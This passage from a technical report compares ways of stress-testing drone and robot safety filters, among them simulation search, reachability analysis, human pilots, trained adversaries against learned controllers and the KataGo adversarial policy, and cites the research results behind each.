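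A full simulation of one such flight can take several minutes, so the program first tries each layout in a simplified simulator that is about ten times faster. This simulator runs the real planning software but treats the drone as a point that moves at up to 3 m/s. The program then runs the full simulation only for layouts that look dangerous in the simplified one.

The same group later replaced the simplified simulator with a neural network that predicts the drone's closest approach from the positions and sizes of two boxes. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) trained the network on data from 2,716 simulated flights of one mission. To use it on another mission, they rotate and shift the new route to line up with the original. On average, 42% of the layouts selected using the network brought the drone within 1.5 m of a box in the full simulator,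 compared with about 10% of layouts from the random generator that had supplied the training data.

Training the network took 2,716 flights. At the rates above, the same number of random tests would find about 270 dangerous layouts. The network needs about 850 further simulations to catch up, so it is worthwhile mainly for people who test many missions. Its predictions are also less reliable on routes unlike the original. Two routes can look the same on a map while the drone enters one of them faster or from a turn, and Shrinah and colleagues found that the predictions didn't always transfer.

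As with falsification, each layout that the full simulator confirms does make the simulated drone fail, but a search that finds no such layout does not prove that none exists.

### Working backwards from the crash

Reachability analysis can show that a crash is impossible, at least for the drone in the equations. For a drone with a safety filter, it works as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the drone is touching an obstacle.
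2. Mark every state from which some pilot command would, despite the filter, take the drone into a marked state a moment later.
3. Repeat the second step until it has covered the chosen length of time.

If the drone starts in an unmarked state, no sequence of commands can crash it within that time. This result covers all 10^80 sequences without anyone running each one.

In the wall example, suppose the drone can accelerate at 5 m/s² and the only obstacle is the wall. The filter brakes 0.3 m early, and its commands arrive 0.1 s late. A pilot who flies straight at the wall from rest needs 0.9 m to reach 3 m/s, and the filter then starts to brake 1.2 m from the wall. The pilot can therefore force a crash from a standing start more than 2.1 m away. A direct run from closer in fails, but with more time and a large room the pilot can back away first, so the analysis marks all of those starting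 points too. The analysis finds the flaw without any flights, but if the engineers leave the delay out of the model, it marks no starting points and the drone appears safe.

The analysis can treat anything outside the controller's power as an opponent. *Safe Platooning of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles via Reachability* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2015) applies it to drones flying in single file, with a second drone as the opponent. The first drone tries to stay clear while the second tries to hit it and can react to everything the first does. The calculation gives each state a value, the smallest safety margin that would occur if both drones played perfectly. Where the value is zero or less, the first drone can't be sure of escaping.

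The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, counted two drones as colliding if they came within 2 m of each other in both horizontal directions. Their guarantee lasts 1.5 seconds, which they assumed was long enough for a faulty drone to leave the formation's altitude. It also covers only one rogue drone at a time at a given altitude, because a second may leave no manoeuvre that avoids both.

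The main obstacle is the size of the calculation. The software stores a value for every point on a grid, so each added variable multiplies the work. With 50 grid points per variable, the six variables in the Berkeley model give about 16 billion points. The group made this manageable by splitting the problem into smaller parts that don't interact. The thirteen variables of the racing drone described earlier would give about 10^22 points. Engineers therefore simplify the model, and the guarantee then applies to the simplified model.

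### When the same test passes and fails

A simulated drone can behave differently when the same test is repeated, because PX4 and its simulator contain some randomness, for instance in the sensors and the route planning. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) ran each of their obstacle layouts nine times, for about 5,000 flights. In borderline layouts, the drone passed safely in some runs and failed in others, or took different routes around the boxes.

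A single pass is therefore weak evidence. If a drone fails a test one time in three, it has a 67% chance of passing once, a 13% chance of passing five times in a row, and a 2.6% chance of passing nine times in a row. A search is especially vulnerable to chance results because it is designed to move toward borderline cases. It may keep a change that had no effect because the drone happened to fail on that run, or discard a useful change because the drone happened to pass. Repeating each test reduces this problem, but the same number of runs then covers several times fewer tests.

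The researchers searched for layouts in which the drone came close to the boxes and its nine paths differed widely. They assumed that inconsistent paths meant the planner was handling the layout poorly.

Simulation still allows comparisons that a pilot can't offer. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several filters identical tests, with even the walking person who got in the way following the same path. One filter was SAFER-Splat, from the Stanford trial, in a version adapted to a wheeled robot. Three navigation programs each steered the robot through three virtual scenes, with 100 trials for each combination of program and scene. Across these combinations, the share of trials without a collision ranged from 55% to 85% with SAFER-Splat, compared with 31% to 70% without a filter.

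These results don't contradict the Stanford trial, in which only the drone moved. Yoo and colleagues also had to rewrite the filter for a robot that can't move sideways, and they tested it as a competitor to their own. But the walking person doesn't account for all the collisions. In the worst set, 21% of trials ended with the robot hitting a stationary obstacle, although the navigation programs weren't designed to crash it.

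### What a pilot adds

| Method | Coverage | Repeatability | Cost | Realism | Ability to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted command | Narrow but known | High | Low | Simulator or real drone | None |
| Random sampling | Wide, but thin for rare combinations | High if the random choices are saved | Many cheap runs | Usually a simulator | None |
| Falsification and adaptive stress testing | Concentrated near failures | Good for the failures found | Often hundreds of runs or more | Usually a simulator | Follows a score |
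| Obstacle search | Layouts, with the mission fixed | Varies in borderline cases | Up to several minutes a run | Detailed simulator | Follows a score |
| Reachability analysis | Every input in the model | Exact | Grows steeply with each variable | Equations only | Not needed |
| Pilot | Unknown unless the team logs it | Low | Working hours and broken drones | Real drone | Uses judgement |

The pilot's greatest advantage is flying the real drone, with its real motors, radio and delays, whereas a simulator contains only what its programmers put in. For several months, the *HIFuzz* team's drones had a fault that occurred in about one of every seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. Twenty real take-offs would have a 95% chance of showing such a fault, which even a million simulated ones would apparently have missed.

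People also make mistakes that programmers don't think of. In the field, the supervising pilots in *HIFuzz* nearly always remembered to move the throttle after take-off, but under stress they often left it slightly out of place, with serious consequences. In the fully automated stage, Chambers and colleagues had to imagine how a person would react. After learning what pilots did, they redesigned the take-off so that nobody had to move the throttle.

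A detailed PX4 simulation can take several minutes, so running simulations one at a time may save little time over real flights. The trial proposed earlier fits 180 flights into about 15 hours, or one every five minutes. But a computer can run many simulations at once, all night, without breaking anything.

Pilots can also act on signs that no one has turned into a score. An earlier section suggested going back to a corner where the drone had hesitated, and the 2025 study of repeated tests supports this up to a point. Three of its researchers labelled simulated flights by eye and found that erratic steering preceded 64% to 89% of the unsafe situations, depending on the set of flights. Between 50% and 74% of the erratic episodes led to an unsafe situation. A pilot who follows up every hesitation will waste some attempts and miss the failures that come without warning, but has a much better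 guide than chance. Once somebody has noticed that erratic steering matters, testers can give a computer the same guide, as Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues did.

One study, *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, comes close to comparing a pilot with an automated test of the same filter. In addition to the scripted attack, it included a test in a forest, where a human operator deliberately tried to fly the drone into tree trunks and foliage. The filter prevented every collision in the forest. The script caused some crashes in simulation, which might suggest that it is better than the pilot at causing crashes.

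The numbers don't support that conclusion. The researchers show two of the pilot's attempts, one at a trunk and one at a spruce, but don't say how many there were. The script caused a crash in 3% of flights with three pillars and no noise or delay. A pilot with the same success rate would have a 54% chance of causing no crashes in 20 attempts. The script also attacked a simplified drone, while the pilot attacked a real one. A fair comparison would give both the same drone, obstacles and number of attempts, and would count the distinct faults each found as well as the crashes.

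### From a near miss to a search and back

The two approaches work well together because a pilot's flight can give a search a realistic starting point. Suppose a pilot flies the drone from the wall example at 2.8 m/s and it stops 2 cm from the wall. The team can then proceed as follows:

1. Load the pilot's logged commands and the drone's starting state into the simulator, and replay the flight.
2. Check that the simulated drone does the same thing. If the simulator has no radio delay, it will stop 30 cm from the wall instead of 2 cm. A difference of 28 cm at 2.8 m/s corresponds to 0.1 s, so the mismatch itself reveals the delay.
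3. Correct the simulator and start a falsification search from the pilot's commands. It should soon find that slightly faster runs end in a crash.
4. Fly the worst case on the real drone, at a foam wall inside a net, and repeat it several times.

In the last step, it is better for software to send the commands, because a person can't reproduce them exactly. The software should trigger each command at a set speed and distance from the wall instead of at a set time. With a set time, small differences at take-off would grow during the flight, and the drone might reach the wall too slowly to test anything.

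If the real drone doesn't crash, the simulator is still wrong somewhere, or the real flight didn't match the planned one. The log usually shows which. A pilot can then try variations on the attack by hand, and any new near miss goes back to the first step.

Researchers have built both halves of this loop, though not for hostile pilots. Surrealist, the baseline program in the 2024 competition, was designed to recreate real flights in simulation and make their surroundings more difficult. *HIFuzz* goes the other way, from simulation to the field, with a safety review in between. The team examines each failure, fixes the cause and repeats the simulated test before anyone flies it for real. The paper describes one such field test, which confirmed that a repair worked. In a crash trial, the team would also want to fly the attack before the repair, since only that flight can show whether the real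 drone crashes as the simulated one did.

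## How do these trials relate to red-teaming of learned controllers?

A crash trial is an informal kind of red-teaming. People try to make a system fail and change tactics as they see how it responds. If the system doesn't fail, the result means little unless readers know how hard they tried. Red teams usually agree in advance what they may inspect and interfere with and how long they have, use several attackers, and attack again after the engineers have made repairs. The HACMS testers, for example, had six weeks and the source code, and they returned after the engineers had rebuilt the software. The accounts of the piloted drone trials described earlier mention hardly any of these practices.

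The gaps matter most when a neural network flies the drone or chooses its route. Engineers can often work out where a hand-written rule is likely to fail. A stopping-distance formula, for instance, may fail when the drone is fast, heavy or slow to respond. A network's weak spots need not follow any such pattern, and they may be too narrow for a pilot to find, whether flying well or badly. Suppose a controller fails at a particular combination of speed, tilt and rotation that pilots reach on one flight in 10,000. A trial of 108 flights has about a 1% chance of including it, but a learned planner with a systematic flaw could produce the same combination on every trip.

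Networks can also reverse their commands much faster than a pilot's thumb can, as with the Delft drone. So a filter's success against a pilot doesn't show that it would stop a faulty learned policy.

### One filter, a person and a bad policy

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) tested the same filter with a human operator and with a deliberately poor learned policy. The robot was an arm handling an open bag of Skittles, and a spill counted as a failure. Spilling is hard to define with a formula, so the researchers trained one network to predict how a compressed version of the camera images (the latent state) would change with each movement, and another to recognise a spill. The filter uses both to estimate when a spill is about to become unavoidable, and takes over just before then.

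The person controlled the arm remotely and could handle the bag "however they like", which is different from being told to spill it. In the published examples, the filter blocks a sharp lift from the closed end, slows a side-to-side movement and does not interfere with a safe lift from the open end. The paper presents these results as qualitative and gives no count of attempts.

The poor policy had learned from people lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so nothing in its training showed that this was dangerous. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it did so in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter helped a lot, but it still failed in about a quarter of the runs. If it failed equally often with a person, there would be a 21% chance of five attempts without a spill, so a few successful demonstrations would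 not reveal the problem.

The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags in unfamiliar colours, but failed with classic and peanut M&M's, which came in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that their prediction network had not learned how such bags move. An operator who tried every possible movement with the original bag would not have discovered this failure.

### How to train an adversary

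Instead of asking a person to find a network's weak spots, engineers can train a second network to do it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts a network by trial and error to increase a score. It works like this:

1. Freeze the controller, so that it cannot change during the attack.
2. Give the adversary something to control, such as the pilot's commands, the wind or errors in the sensor readings, and set realistic limits on each.
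3. Run many simulations, and score the adversary by how quickly the controller fails.
4. Adjust the adversary to raise its score, and repeat.

Falsification produces a sequence of commands for one flight, while this method produces an attacker that reacts to the robot's behavior and can start from a new position.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, used this method against controllers for four-legged robots. Their objective, slightly simplified, is

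maximise over θ: E[ Σ γᵗ (−aliveₜ + auxₜ) ] − λL(θ)

- θ stands for the adversary's fitted numbers. The controller's own numbers do not appear because they are fixed.
- E is the average over many simulated runs, and Σ adds up the time steps t.
- aliveₜ is 1 as long as the robot has not failed, so the adversary loses a point at every step until it succeeds.
- auxₜ is a small reward for signs of trouble: a tilted body, shaking, or joints pushed beyond their torque limits.
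- γ is slightly less than 1 and makes later steps count for less.
- L(θ) limits how abruptly the adversary's output can change, and λ sets the weight of this term. Without it, the adversary tends to jump between extremes in a way that real disturbances rarely do.

Suppose γ is 0.99, the adversary acts 50 times a second, and the last two terms are zero. A fall after one second scores about −39, a fall after five seconds about −92, and no fall −100. Training therefore favours attacks that cause falls quickly and reliably.

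To attack a drone's safety filter in this way, engineers could let the adversary move the sticks, count a collision as the failure, and reward the adversary for getting close to obstacles at speed. They would need to choose the reward carefully. Shi, Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the adversary whenever the controller did its job badly. The robot followed its speed commands poorly but didn't fall, because the adversary could score well by making it walk badly. The attack also failed when they removed the penalty for each step that the robot survived. An adversary that causes no crashes may therefore have been given the wrong reward.

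### A hundred volunteers and one program

The same researchers ran one of the few direct comparisons between people and a trained adversary. They invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to knock over a simulated robot as it walked across flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The volunteers could use a joystick to push its body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction and to override its sideways and turning commands. After learning the controls, each had five minutes to make it fall.

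Three of the 100 people made the robot fall. On average, their attacks took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds to work. The trained adversary took 1.38 seconds, even though the researchers limited it to five changes a second, to match a human hand, and withheld the robot's joint measurements.

The adversary was trained against this exact controller, whereas the volunteers had only five minutes each, or a little over eight hours altogether. They might have done better with more practice or a hint. But some published demonstrations seem to offer only about five minutes of attack by one or two people. If 3% of such volunteers can find a flaw, a team of six has an 83% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of finding it would require 99 people.

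Scripted tests did no better than most of the volunteers. The researchers applied four standard kinds of push, including random pushes and pushes of maximum force in random directions, and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. An adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time, so the timing and direction of the pushes mattered more than their strength.

Their second target was a controller that had helped a team win DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. The adversary could send walking commands of up to 0.5 m/s and falsify the robot's estimate of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees. The attack toppled the robot in simulation and destabilised the real one, which an emergency stop kept from falling. With the tilt error limited to 2 degrees, the attack failed both in simulation and on the real robot. A 3-degree error is plausible, since the real robot's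 estimate was sometimes off by almost that much on a flat indoor floor.

In simulation, the researchers also tested which kinds of attack the adversary needed. Within the set limits, commands, false tilt readings and pushes never made this robot fall when used alone, but any two together did. A drone could therefore withstand every stick movement in a crash trial and still crash when an ordinary command coincides with an ordinary sensor error.

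The same method that defeated neural networks also defeated a conventional controller, which plans each movement with an explicit model of the robot. Engineers can inspect that model's equations, but inspecting them may not reveal the attack.

There is more data on human and automated attacks against large language models, because each attempt takes so few resources. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and users chose their own methods, so part of the gap may be due to the skill of those who knew how to automate.

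### The flaw in superhuman Go programs

The best-known evidence that a system can perform excellently on average and still have a serious flaw comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human professional. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won despite playing so poorly that human amateurs could easily beat it.

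Its most effective strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Strong players had used programs like KataGo for years without noticing this weakness, but people could exploit it once a machine had found it. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, had won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

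*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against this attack: extra training on positions of this kind, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the attacks already known, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

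Like a Go program's record of wins against ordinary opponents, a drone's record of clean flights against ordinary pilots doesn't rule out a simple way to defeat it. But the Go adversary's success rate doesn't carry over to drones. The adversary makes half the moves in the game and trains on a perfect copy of the board, whereas someone attacking a drone usually controls much less and has to rely on an imperfect simulator. A trick that depends on exact timing may fail in real air. The drone's filter can also slow down or stop while there is still room, which a Go program cannot do.

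The most useful lesson for a crash trial may be to have a trained adversary look for attacks before people do. A team could train one in simulation, describe its attacks to the pilots, and ask them to try variations on the real drone. This would also make the trial proposed earlier a harder test in its second session, when pilots know the filter's suspected weaknesses.

### Adversaries for aircraft

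Researchers have been attacking learned drone controllers for several years. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claims the first method for generating attacks on a drone guided by deep reinforcement learning, and proposes ways to detect them during flight. *ASGARD* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of defence. Engineers can train the controller against disturbances or corrupted commands so that it copes better with them, or they can use separate software to deal with corrupted commands as they appear. *ASGARD* takes the second approach.

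*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives a measure of how much random testing can miss. The researchers had a simulated aeroplane fly a loop while its aerodynamics were altered, either at random or by a trained adversary. They ran 1,000 trials of each kind with each of two controllers. For a learned controller that had trained against such an adversary, the average maximum deviation from the path was 6.50 m with random changes and 8.02 m with adversarial ones. For the baseline controller, the figures were 9.90 m and 12.12 m. Both controllers strayed more than a fifth farther when the adversary chose the changes. This difference is much less dramatic than the Go result. It would matter if there were a wall 10 m from the path, but it doesn't show that either controller had a hidden fatal flaw.

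In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), an adversary learned when to interfere with a simulated quadrotor's control. It caused a failure in every condition tested, including those where its information about the drone's movement was noisy or incomplete. It also beat two scripted attackers on the paper's own measure. The simulated quadrotor moved in a vertical plane, so the result is weak evidence of how a particular real drone would respond.

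A network can also approximate the reachability analysis described in the previous section, which otherwise needs an enormous grid. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) does this for a simulated quadrotor with six variables. The drone must reach a target without hitting the ground or tilting too far, while the wind always blows in the most harmful way within set limits. Without the grid, the result is less exact, so the researchers checked the network's predictions by simulating flights from 2,048 random starting states. An adversary that relies on an approximate calculation may not find the true worst case.

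### Filters that train against an opponent

Engineers can also include an adversary from the start and train the filter against it. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) treats safety as a game between a controller, which tries to keep the robot from failing, and a disturbance, which tries to make it fail. A third network, the critic, estimates who will win from each state. The game rests on this equation, leaving out a discount factor:

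V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) }

Here g(x) is the safety margin in the current state x, x′ is the next state, and u and d are the choices of the controller and the disturbance. V(x) is the smallest margin under perfect play, as in the Berkeley analysis of two drones. When V gets too low, the filter takes over from whatever was controlling the robot.

The researchers trained such a filter for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in a simulation with pulls of up to 50 newtons. A person then tugged at the real robot from different angles, trying to bring it down. The robot stayed up for the full 25-second test, despite pulls that peaked above 120 newtons. A filter from an earlier method, trained with the same 50-newton limit, failed under pulls that peaked below 120 newtons.

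This resembles a crash trial more closely than most automated tests do, because the person could watch the robot and adjust. But the person pulled on the robot's body rather than sending it commands. The two filters also faced different pulls, and the published comparison shows one sequence of pulls for each. Surviving 120 newtons doesn't prove that the robot has more than twice the safety margin it trained for, because a poorly timed pull of 120 newtons may be easier to resist than a well-timed one of 50. In the work by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, strong pushes at random moments did nothing, while well-timed pushes within the same limit always worked.

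A simpler experiment in *MAGICS* shows how much the choice of opponent matters. The researchers trained three controllers to balance a simulated pendulum and three disturbances to knock it over, then tested each controller against each disturbance.

| Controller | Games won against the baseline disturbance | Games won against the MAGICS disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 80.75% | 66.5% |
| MAGICS without one component | 83.0% | 51.5% |
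| Baseline | 80.25% | 61.25% |

All three controllers look about equally good against the weaker opponent, but the one that scores highest there does worst against the stronger opponent. An unskilled pilot could similarly mislead a team that is comparing two safety filters.

Training against an opponent also has a limit that more testing by the same opponent will not reveal. The proof in *MAGICS* is local: if training starts close enough to a balance point, it settles there, and neither side can then do better by changing slightly, so a completely different attack may still succeed. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the method for robots that compete with each other and describes the result as an approximation to the analysis that would give a perfect filter.

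A trial's result also depends on when scoring stops. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a filter for a four-legged robot that has to jump a 25-centimetre gap while, in simulation, a trained adversary pushes it with up to 30 newtons. Another filter often got the robot across but left it vulnerable to falling on landing or soon afterwards. Similarly, a drone trial that counts a flight as safe once the drone has stopped in front of a wall can miss a later loss of control.

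#### Filters on humanoid robots

In *Not an Accident* (October 2026), Bao, Li and colleagues tested seven safety filters on humanoid robots, including CBFs and others of the same general family as the ones in this report. Without tampering with the software or the sensors, the researchers found requests that were acceptable on their own but left the robot in a state from which the filter could not prevent a failure during its next task. They found such requests for all seven filters in simulation and reproduced a failure for each on a real robot.

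The causes are similar to those in the drone examples. Some filters corrected too weakly for the robot's speed, while others commanded a stronger correction than its joints could produce. Making a filter more forceful could fix the first problem but cause the second. Bao and colleagues also point out that the filters they tested choose only the next command and do not check whether a safe command will exist later. The backup method described earlier addresses that weakness by simulating an emergency stop at every update.

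Their attacker knows the filter, its settings and the positions of the obstacles, which is far more than most crash-trial pilots know. The researchers also say they cannot estimate how common such failures are. Their results show that the failures exist, but don't show that a typical user would run into one. The results are still a reason to start some crash-trial attempts while the drone is moving or has just finished another manoeuvre, because a pilot who begins every run from a calm hover would miss failures of this kind.

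### Training on the failures

Once a team has found a failure, it can repair the controller by adding the attack to its training. Shi, Zhang and colleagues did this with the controller from the Subterranean Challenge, continuing its training with a 5% chance that a robot would face the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept the chance small because constant attacks can make a controller overcautious. Afterwards, newly trained adversaries could not make the robot fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also resisted the attacks while an operator added pushes. Its ability to follow speed commands hardly changed.

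A simpler experiment by the same team shows why the new adversaries were necessary. The researchers first trained a robot's controller to resist an adversary that could push the robot to one side only. They then trained a second adversary that could push to either side. It also succeeded, mostly by pushing towards the side the first had never used. If the team had only replayed the original attack, the controller would have seemed completely fixed.

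Once a failure has been used to retrain a controller, it is no longer an independent test. Replaying it shows whether the repair worked, but evaluating the repaired controller more broadly requires attacks that weren't used in training. The retest after a crash trial should therefore include new pilots as well as the one who found the fault.

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) crashed a drone 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments purely to collect training data. This took about 40 hours of flying. They used a Parrot AR Drone 2.0, the model that the Washington State volunteers flew, with a hull to protect the rotors. The drone flew straight in a random direction until its accelerometer registered a collision, then returned to its starting point and repeated the process.

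The researchers considered having people crash the drone by hand but rejected the idea because human intuition would have biased the data. That bias can help in a crash trial, which aims to find a weakness rather than sample every kind of collision. Flying in random straight lines produces a broad set of collisions, but not ones that take planning, such as a fast turn into a narrowing gap.

The software labelled camera images from the start of each flight as safe to fly towards and those from just before the collision as unsafe, and a network learned to tell the two apart. To steer, the drone applied the network to the left part, the right part and the whole of each new image, and turned towards the side that looked safer.

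Gandhi and colleagues tested the trained network five times in each of six indoor settings, two of which had also supplied training data. In a corridor with a glass door, the drone flew an average of 27.9 m before a collision, compared with 3.1 m for a system that estimated distances from the image. Glass is hard for such a system because the nearest surface looks farther away than it is. People steering by the drone's camera flew it 84.0 m there and did better than the network in three other settings. The network did better than people in a narrow hallway, both empty and partly blocked by chairs. With the chairs, it averaged 86.9 m, compared with 69.3 m for people.
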